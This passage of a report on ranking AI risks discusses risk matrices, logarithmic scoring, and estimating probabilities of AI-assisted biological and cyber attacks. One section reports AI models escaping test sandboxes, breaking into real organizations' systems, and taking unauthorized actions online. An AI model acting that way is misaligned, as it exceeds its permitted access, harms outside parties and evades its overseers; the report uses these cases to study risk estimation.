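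The ranking of risks also depends on where the category limits are set. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel used a multiplier to vary the width of the categories, and in most of their scoring arrangements, small changes in the limits could produce large changes in the ranking. They also found that most of the papers colored their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. In one typical scale, all losses above $20 million share the top category, so a company would treat a loss of just over $20 million like one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

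Krisper lists 24 problems with matrices, several of which are worse for rare events. One is that a small change in an estimate near a category border can cause a large change in the score. If the company lowers its estimate for R5 from 1.1% to 0.9% a year, the likelihood rating drops from 2 to 1 and the score halves. Another is that a single category can't show how unsure the raters are. Experts who put R5 anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 would still have to choose one row.

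People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, but a rare catastrophe belongs at the bottom of the likelihood scale and the top of the impact scale. A rater who avoids both ends might give R5 a likelihood of 2 instead of 1 and an impact of 4 instead of 5, which raises its score from 5 to 8.

Slow feedback is harder to fix. Krisper notes that years may pass between an assessment and the event, and by then the assessors have often left the company. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a way to issue hazard warnings from matrices using probabilistic forecasts, with a consistent method for evaluating the warnings afterward. This works for weather agencies because storms are frequent enough to test the forecasts. A company that rates the risk of a biological attack has no comparable record to check its ratings against.

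### Logarithmic categories

Most of the register's errors disappear if each category covers the same *ratio*, such as a factor of 10, and the company adds the ratings instead of multiplying them. The reason is a basic property of logarithms:

log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

A rating on such a scale is a rounded logarithm, so the sum of the likelihood and impact ratings is roughly the logarithm of the expected loss.

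For the invented register, let a likelihood of 10% to 100% have a rating of 6, and subtract 1 for each factor of 10 below that. Let a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 have a rating of 1, and add 1 for each factor of 10 above that. The second column below has the exact sum of the two logarithms, to base 10:

| Risk | Sum of logarithms | Likelihood rating | Impact rating | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
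| R1: Wrong customer advice | 5.3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| R2: Leak of personal data | 6.0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| R3: Discriminatory hiring output | 6.0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| R4: Help with an attack on infrastructure | 7.0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| R5: Help with a biological attack | 8.4 | 3 | 8 | 11 |

The biological attack now ranks first and the wrong advice last. R2 and R3 still tie, but their expected losses are within about 10% of each other, so the tie hardly matters. The company has to add these ratings, because multiplying them would make R4 and R5 tie at 24.

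Two risks whose sums differ by 1 can still be ranked in the wrong order, because each cell covers a factor of 100 in expected loss. For example, a 0.9% chance of losing $9 billion has a sum of 10 and an expected loss of $81 million, while a 0.011% chance of losing $110 billion has a sum of 11 but an expected loss of about $12 million. If the sums differ by 2 or more and neither risk is in an open-ended category, the order is always right, which is a far better guarantee than the original matrix offered.

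The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, already uses something similar. It rates hazards for severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales and adds the ratings, as Krisper explains. Hazards with a sum of up to 6 need only ordinary quality management, and sums of 7 to 10 correspond to four increasingly strict safety levels. Moving down from the strictest level to the next can halve the development effort, so a lot of money may depend on how an ambiguous border between categories is read. In the standard's examples, one exposure category is "a few times" a year and the next is once a month or more, so it is unclear where six times a year belongs.

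A logarithmic scale also has to extend to low enough probabilities. The likelihood categories in the UK's National Risk Register each cover a factor of five, except the lowest, which covers everything below 0.2%. R5 would be in that category together with events a million times less likely.

Even on a long enough scale, the ratings depend on the probability estimates. If R5's probability were 100 times lower than the company thinks, its sum would be 9, the same as the data leak. The ratings also depend on how finely the company divides its list, a problem that the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* calls "accident splitting". If the company listed ten equally likely routes to the biological attack separately, each would have a likelihood rating of 2 and a sum of 10, the same as R4.

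### More impact categories, or more weight on impact

A company that doesn't want to rebuild both scales might keep its likelihood categories and extend the impact scale, adding a rating for each factor of 10 above $10 million. R4 would then have an impact of 7 and R5 an impact of 9, which separates the two attacks. Krisper suggests that an additional extreme level can also counter people's reluctance to use the ends of the scale.

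But R5's likelihood rating is still 1, so its score is 9, below the ordinary risks' scores of 12 and 15. To outscore the wrong customer advice, R5 would need an impact rating of 16, which means a loss of at least $1 quintillion. Adding categories repairs the compression at the top of the impact scale, but the score is still calculated by multiplying the two ratings.

Giving impact more weight can reverse the ranking. The Army's weights of 0.6 for impact and 0.4 for likelihood did not change the order of the register. If the company adds its original ratings and raises the impact weight to two-thirds, all five risks tie. At 0.7, the order reverses, with R4 and R5 scoring 3.8, R2 and R3 scoring 3.7 and R1 scoring 3.6. The whole ranking therefore depends on whether the weight is 0.6 or 0.7, and nothing in the evidence determines which it should be.

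The higher weight also raises risks that should rank last. A 1-in-a-billion chance of losing $11 million would now also score 3.8 and rank above the data leak, because the new weight moves the whole cell up the ranking without narrowing the range of risks it covers.

### Replacing likelihood with vulnerability

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review methods from other industries for companies that want to build AI systems as capable as humans. They "strongly recommend" risk matrices and describe two versions. One combines consequence with likelihood, and the other combines it with the vulnerability of the system at stake.

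Vulnerability is an attractive measure for catastrophes without a track record. A company can't count past biological attacks that used its model, but it can have testers try to get past its safeguards. Suppose the testers usually succeed, and the company gives R5 a vulnerability of 4 out of 5. R5 then scores 20. The three ordinary risks can't score higher than that, even with a vulnerability of 5, because their impact ratings are only 3 or 4.

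Rating vulnerability instead of likelihood leaves out the chance that anyone will attempt an attack. Vulnerability corresponds roughly to the second half of NIST's likelihood rating for attacks, the chance that an attempt does harm. A weakness that thousands of people want to exploit therefore gets the same rating as one that nobody wants to exploit. The impact scale is also still open-ended. Rating vulnerability is probably better than guessing at likelihoods for finding weak safeguards, but it does not measure risk.

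Koessler and Schuett looked for methods that can handle low-probability, high-impact events, so their endorsement of matrices is somewhat surprising. Their reason is that matrices enable comparison and prioritization, but Cox's results imply that this holds only for matrices with suitable scales. Koessler and Schuett do say that the methods they review are not sufficient for catastrophic AI risks and that companies should use several together.

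### Action priority tables in the car industry

Car industry associations in the United States and Germany replaced the risk priority number in their joint 2019 handbook on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection, but instead of multiplying the ratings they look up the combination in a table, which assigns an action priority of high, medium or low. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

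The action priority table gives the deceptive AI system high priority and the middling failure medium priority. This corrects their ranking by risk priority number, which put the deceptive system lower.

However, any failure with an occurrence rating of 1 has low priority, whatever its severity. The handbook reserves that rating for failures that the design has made impossible. This rule is reasonable for a brake pedal, but it becomes dangerous if raters treat a very small probability as zero, as people tend to do. As before, the top category of the severity scale has no upper limit.

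Krisper objects to the old number because easy detection lowers it without making the hazard less severe. The tables only partly fix this problem. A failure with a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 2 still drops to low priority if the engineers expect to detect it reliably. An AI company that overestimated its ability to detect deception would therefore give deception too little attention.

### How people read matrices

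A better matrix helps little if the board misreads it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes two randomized online experiments with participants who matched the UK population by age and sex. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions that compared risks, such as which risk's likelihood had been reduced the most. Each level on the scales was five times the one below.

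In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger toward the top right, or a short paragraph of text. Their average scores were 7.60, 7.20, 7.75 and 7.21 out of 18, respectively, so every group averaged less than half of the questions right. Only the people who saw the logarithmic matrix scored significantly higher than those who read the text, and the difference was small.

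The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Half saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the previous one. The average score was 7.61 with the ordinary numbers and 10.39 with the geometric ones. Part of this gain was nearly guaranteed, because one set of questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than the other, and people could read the answer off the geometric labels. But the gain remained substantial when the researchers left those questions out.

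The grid mattered much less. The best matrix scored 11.05, compared with 10.91 for plain text with geometric labels and a separate key. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the experiments, combined the geometric labels with the growing cells in a new design. According to the centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, the UK used a matrix of this shape in its 2020 National Risk Register.

These results suggest that the company could improve its logarithmic register by labeling the levels 1, 10, 100 and so on, and multiplying the labels, which is equivalent to adding the ratings. R5 would then score 1 billion and R1 would score 1 million. A board could see at a glance that the biological attack is about 1,000 times as large as R1, which is close to the true ratio of expected losses, about 1,300. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such large numbers could make a rough guess look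 precise.

The experiments tested whether people understood ratings that someone else had assigned. They did not test whether the ratings were right or whether people who used matrices made better decisions. Most participants had no experience with matrices. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched for published studies showing that matrices improve risk management decisions, and according to JPT they found none.

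### The case for keeping matrices

Matrices remain popular despite these problems. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, describes them as the most widespread risk management tool, lists their weaknesses and builds an improved one. Cox recommended using matrices with caution rather than banning them, and carefully explaining the judgments embedded in them.

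In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017), a risk consultant, says that matrices keep a workshop on track, get people to discuss what could go wrong and show the results in a form an audience can quickly take in. The discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that most of the flaws appear only when an organization uses a matrix in isolation, which he says is rare. He recommends defining each risk and category clearly and analyzing the costs and benefits of treatment separately. He also quotes Cox as saying that matrices are "too widespread (and convenient)" to make abandoning them attractive.

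Much of this is persuasive for ordinary risks. Talbot argues that whether a risk is third or fourth on the list hardly matters as long as it gets attention, and a company comparing data leaks with biased hiring can accept that imprecision. The argument fails when the largest risk is ranked last, because the list then keeps it from getting attention. A good discussion doesn't help either if the board sees only the top ten risks.

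Talbot also understates how much the arithmetic matters. He adds the ratings in his example and says that multiplying them would give the same practical results, but in the Army's matrix, switching from adding to multiplying drops a rare catastrophe below a negligible event in the ranking.

His advice on impact is harder to apply to catastrophes. He tells organizations to rate the worst *credible* scenario instead of the worst case. For someone who slips on a wet kitchen floor, that means bruises or a sprain, although people occasionally die from these falls. For an AI model that could help with a biological attack, the dispute is largely about whether the worst case is credible, so a skeptical team could exclude R5 before anyone rated it. To get around this, Talbot suggests entering the minor injury, the major injury and the death as separate risks with their own ratings. An AI company could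 do the same with harmless biology questions, a failed attack and a mass-casualty attack, and would then at least have to write down a likelihood for the last one.

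## Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe that has not happened

The invented company gave the biological attack (R5) a yearly probability of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, and even the repaired ranking depends heavily on that number. Because no such attack has happened, the company has to estimate the probability from that absence, from a model of the steps leading to an attack, or from expert judgment.

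### What a clean record shows

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper bound for p at the value where such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

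For R5, one trial could be one company selling a capable model for one year without an attack. These are the exact bounds, which differ noticeably from 3/n only when there are few trials:

| Clean record | Trials | 95% upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| One company for 3 years | 3 | 63% |
| 20 companies for 3 years | 60 | 4.9% |
| 20 companies for 10 years | 200 | 1.5% |
| 20 companies for 300 years | 6,000 | 0.05% |

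Even if 20 companies go three years without a catastrophe, the yearly probability could still be almost 100 times the hypothetical company's estimate. Lowering the upper bound to 0.0005 would require about 6,000 company-years without a catastrophe.

The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. A company that entered 4.9% as the probability for R5 would get an expected loss of about $24 billion a year, while one that took the clean record as proof of safety would enter zero. The record justifies neither entry, because sixty clean trials are unsurprising whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

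*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) points out that there is little data on harm from AI, but that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on their probability. If nobody has deliberately started an epidemic in 50 years, for example, the bound is about 5.8% a year. But this calculation assumes that the risk was the same every year, and for most of those years no attacker had a capable AI model, so the record is not much evidence about the risk when attackers have one.

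The trials also have to be independent. Companies that train on similar data and copy each other's safeguards probably share weaknesses, so 60 company-years contain less information than 60 independent trials.

### Multiplying the steps

A catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong, and some of them happen often enough to study. Probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear industry has long used, breaks the sequence leading to harm into these steps and estimates the likelihood of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the approach to AI systems. Analysts often start with a fault tree, which works backward from the catastrophe to the combinations of failures that could cause it, or an event tree, which works forward from a first failure to its possible consequences.

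If an attacker has to complete every step, the analyst multiplies the probabilities:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × ...

The vertical bar means "given". If either of two methods is enough to complete a step, and they succeed independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability of completing the step is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The estimated likelihood of a multi-step attack can depend heavily on whether each step's probability is conditional on success in the earlier steps. Suppose only 10% of would-be attackers can complete each of three steps. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.1%. But attackers who manage the first step are likely to be skilled and well funded. If 80% of them also manage the second, and 80% of those manage the third, the answer is 6.4%, or 64 times higher. An analyst who treats the steps as independent can make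 almost any attack look impossible by listing enough of them.

Modest help from AI could also be dangerous because the chances of success at each step multiply. An attacker who must complete five steps, with a 50% chance at each, succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attacker succeeds almost 8% of the time, about two and a half times as often.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. They then adjust the result for how the developer releases the model, since anyone can copy a model with public weights and remove its safeguards. For cyberattacks, they start from an outside estimate of about $500 billion in global damage per year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs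 as illustrative. For biological attacks, they judge the evidence too thin to support a number.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

The organization SaferAI has built more detailed models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

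The researchers split an attack's chance of success by tactic, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods. They connect the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each probability depends on the ones that lead into it. In this network, every factor depends on the hardest tasks that an AI model can solve in two hacking benchmarks. The researchers then run a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a value for every factor from its range. This produces a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

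In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of late 2025 did more damage than attackers without AI. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and language models simulated the experts in the other eight. The two scenarios where damage fell deserve little weight, because the decreases arose partly from the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than those in the no-AI model.

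In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

Any model of this kind also leaves out routes to catastrophe that nobody listed. Murray and colleagues favored scenarios with a long history and removed ones they considered unrealistic. This approach is sensible for predicting next year's ransomware losses but would tend to exclude an unprecedented disaster. Koessler and Schuett think that fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which involve political and economic factors as well as failing components.

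### A model of lone-wolf bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does put a number on a biological attack. The report, from the nonprofit GovAI, covers a single route, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Its model has six parameters, with separate values for biology PhDs, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. These are the values for the bachelor's group:

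| Parameter | Without AI help | With strong AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Share whom others would still catch or stop | 33% | 33% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

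"Strong AI help" means that AI enables an extra 10% of this group to make an influenza virus and also helps attackers write plans that an expert panel finds satisfactory. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. (These are central results from a simulation, so multiplying the values in the table doesn't reproduce them exactly.)

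The ranges are very wide. The 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (forecasters with a strong record of accuracy) reviewed the report and gave their own figures. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. These medians are fairly close to Righetti's estimates, but they are not fully independent because the reviewers had just read the report's model.

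Righetti's figures cover the whole world. The increase due to AI is about 0.85 percentage points (0.0085) a year, and if 20 developers contributed equally, each would account for about 0.0004. That is close to the invented company's 0.0005 for R5, but Righetti's epidemic would kill about 50 times as many people.

The weakest input is probably the share of people who would try to kill strangers with a virus. It affects the result as much as the laboratory step does. Researchers can test whether graduates are able to do the laboratory work, but they can't run an experiment to find out whether three in 100 million people or three in 10 million would attempt such an attack.

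### What a laboratory trial adds

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory step directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

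Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further through most of the procedures. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This is much better evidence about the laboratory step than a benchmark score. A company using Righetti's model for the AI of mid-2025 should keep that step close to its no-AI value, because the trial did not find anything close to a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people succeeding. But the trial can't rule out an increase that large. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in either group, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.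 The 95% confidence interval for the core tasks extends to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. That would be a success rate of about 17%, just over 10 percentage points above the internet group's.

The result is even weaker evidence about later models. The participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Developers have since released much stronger models. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so even when a trial is quick, companies have begun to replace the models it tested by the time the results are published. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, and note that people will also get better at using AI.

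A company assessing a new model could repeat the trial, or start from the old result and raise the upper end of the range. Either way, it needs other sources to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, whether anyone would stop them and how many would die, because the trial did not test these. More such experiments seem likely. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on November 24, 2026 for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things.

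### When test models entered real systems

Sometimes a step in the chain happens. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

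Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, reports that the cases dated back to April. Anthropic found them only when it searched more than 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's search missed a fourth case, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

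The episode shows that an apparently clean record can lead people to underestimate a risk. Before the search, someone who assumed that all 141,000 runs were clean would have put the upper bound at about 1 in 47,000 per run. Four incidents in 141,000 runs is about 1 in 35,000, which is above that bound. The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial, because four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. The smaller set is more relevant because Anthropic chose it to cover the tests in which Claude could have reached the internet.

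The size of the update depends on what a company believed beforehand. Suppose it was 90% confident that such break-ins are rare, with a 1% chance per year, and gave a 10% chance that they are common, with a 50% chance per year. Its overall estimate was then about 6%. After one incident, Bayes' rule gives:

P(common | incident) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

The estimate for the next year rises to about 43%, seven times the old one. If the probabilities of the other steps between a break-in and a catastrophe stay the same, the probability of the whole chain also rises sevenfold. That probability may still be low, because the model would also have to reach a system that many lives depend on and do serious damage before anyone stopped it.

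The company should also revise its estimates for other steps. Nobody noticed the April break-in for months, so the probability of quick detection should be lower in any risk model that relies on the developer to detect and stop a rogue system. Steps that looked independent can also fail together, as they did here when one configuration error both removed the barrier to the internet and made the models' instructions false.

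Fixing the configuration would justify lowering the estimate again, but probably not all the way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access. However, the models in all these tests ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the rate for released products could be much lower. This evidence has little bearing on R5, since that attack does not involve breaking into a computer system. The invented company should first add an entry to its register, because none of its five risks covers a model that attacks outsiders on its own while doing a task.

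### Asking experts

Where there are no experiments or incidents, companies have to rely on judgment. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is probably the largest such study on AI risk. It collected answers from 272 experts in 37 countries over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts gave one set of estimates assuming that nobody adds further safeguards against AI risks, and another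 assuming that companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | No further safeguards (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
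| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | At least 5% |

Even with pragmatic measures, the experts' average estimate was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks. The study did not define these measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates varied far more widely than these intervals, especially for the probability of catastrophe. An average can also hide a split among experts. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 9.9%, even though none of them gave an estimate near that.

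The panel may well have been too pessimistic. The experts volunteered for a survey about AI risk and rated only the risks they specialize in. Specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those estimates were for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The definitions are too different to tell how much of the gap is real disagreement.

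Hong and colleagues' trial offers a rare check on forecasts in this area. Before the results, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% without it would complete the core tasks. Both figures were much too high, and so was the predicted difference. This is a good reason to test expert forecasts whenever possible, though one trial can't show that experts always overestimate AI risks.

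The invented company would also struggle to turn the panel's answer into a figure for R5. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers much more than biology. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, and the study doesn't indicate how much of that to assign to one company's model. The severity doesn't match either, because an attack with 50,000 deaths is only "severe" on the panel's scale, although the company values those deaths at $500 billion.

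A company can get more useful answers by asking narrower questions. For their ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts about one factor at a time. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and then answered again. They disagreed most about quantities with no natural limit, such as the number of attackers. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. To catch such errors, someone has to read the experts' reasons as well as collect their numbers.

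### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An analysis can be careful and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, and the risk would then be one in a thousand:

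P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the original result. About 91% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1% chance of a serious mistake is not especially high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

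"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors in a risk analysis into theory, model and calculation, and multiplies the chances that each is adequate to get P(A), the probability that the analysis is sound. For R5, the model is the most doubtful part, since it may omit a route to the catastrophe or treat related steps as independent. If the company is 99% sure of the theory, 92% sure of the model and 99% sure of the arithmetic, P(A) is about 90%. If R5 has a 1% probability when the analysis is wrong, its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0015, which is three times the original estimate. The same correction would hardly change the 20% chance of a data leak.

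Allowing for errors in the reasoning behind an estimate matters most when the estimate is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the reasoning is far larger than that, so the figure cannot be the whole estimate of the risk.

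Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in an analysis could also mean the true risk is lower than calculated. But when the calculated risk is already close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. Although any analysis could be wrong, they argue that a second, independent one reduces the doubt. If two independent analyses each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. Independent analyses are hard to get for AI, because analysts tend to use the same few studies and consult the same experts.

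The formula is hard to apply because it requires a guess at P(X | not A) that doesn't rely on anything in the analysis. In the example above, changing that guess from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand cuts the total probability from 11 in a million to 2 in a million. The formula is still worth using, because leaving it out amounts to assuming the analysis is certainly right.

### Many developers and many years

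R5's probability of 0.0005 applies to one company for one year. If 20 independent developers each carry the same risk for 10 years, the chance of at least one attack is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^(20 × 10) ≈ 9.5%

Each developer could accurately tell its board that its ten-year risk is about 0.5%, and each would give the attack the lowest likelihood rating on the invented matrix, but the combined risk doesn't appear in any developer's register. NIST raised the problem of aggregate risk in its 2021 concept paper, though here the risk is spread over an industry instead of one company's list.

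The figure assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If the developers all had the same weakness and an attack would succeed with every model or with none, the ten-year chance would be only about 0.5%. The true chance is probably between these two figures, since developers share methods but not every safeguard. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant while models improve. If each developer's probability starts at 0.0005 and rises by a quarter every year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 28%.

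### Are the numbers worth having?

One reason to use numbers is that a ranking needs them anyway. A company that rates R5 as "very unlikely" has already made an implicit estimate of its probability, and writing down a figure lets others see that estimate. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that a prediction of ten times the damage is easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significantly" more harm. Numbers also make it possible to set limits. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

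*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the objection that AI probabilities lack objective evidence by pointing to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned about the launch had no large statistical trials either. If someone has to decide, and doing nothing is also a decision, only rough and disputed probabilities are available.

The objection to such numbers is that they look more precise than they are. A board that sees "0.15%" may take it for a measurement and forget the range around it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their cyber models at this stage. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI is changing so fast that there is no stable scientific consensus, and calculating a probability does not create one.

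Numbers also make it easier to disguise a preferred answer. If someone halved every input in Righetti's model except the share of attackers whom others would stop, expected deaths would fall to 1/32 of the original estimate, though each change alone might look like a reasonable difference of opinion. A developer that estimates its own risk has an incentive to make such changes.

Verbal ratings don't solve this serious problem. A developer can choose "very unlikely" for the same reason, and outsiders then have no inputs to dispute. Anterola and colleagues' refusal to give a figure for biological attacks is more defensible, because they were proposing thresholds that regulators might one day enforce. A company ranking the risks in its register can't decline to estimate, because a risk left blank still gets a place in the ranking.

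### Keeping the range

The company can avoid some false precision by recording a range. Suppose its experts agree only that R5's yearly probability lies between 0.00001 and 0.005. With a loss of $500 billion, the expected loss is between $5 million and $2.5 billion a year. Every probability in that range gets a likelihood rating of 1 on the original matrix, so the 500-fold uncertainty doesn't appear there. In the logarithmic register, R5's sum would range from 10 to 12, which at least shows that the experts are unsure.

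If the company needs a single expected loss, it should average the plausible probabilities rather than simply pick one from the middle of the range. If both ends are equally likely to be right, the average probability is about 0.0025 and the expected loss is about $1.25 billion. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.0002, which gives only $110 million. The average depends almost entirely on the high end, so the company should put most of its effort into finding out whether 0.005 is plausible. Human experts' estimates in the ransomware study were similarly skewed, with an average above the middle half of the results.

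Often the company doesn't need to settle on one figure. Even at the bottom of the range, R5's expected loss of $5 million is larger than the $1 million for the data leak, the largest of the three ordinary risks. The only doubt is whether R5 ranks above or below the attack on infrastructure, at $10 million. R5 would rank below the data leak by expected loss only if its probability were under 1 in 500,000 a year. A record with no catastrophes can't support a figure that low, and an estimate from analysis would have to stay that low after Ord and colleagues' correction.

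## Whether expected loss should decide the ranking

Suppose the company's scales are sound and it knows the true probability and loss for every entry in its register. Ranking by expected loss then puts the biological attack (R5) first, at $250 million a year, and the wrong customer advice (R1) last, at $190,000. Better data would not change this order, but people could still object to it. Some think that expected loss gives catastrophes too little weight, and others think it gives them far too much. (A catastrophe here is a loss at least as large as R5's 50,000 deaths.)

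### The case for expected loss

Risk analysts multiply probability by severity so routinely that *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* calls the product the standard meaning of "risk" in their profession. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the international standard ISO 31000 also advises organizations to prioritize risks by likelihood-weighted impact.

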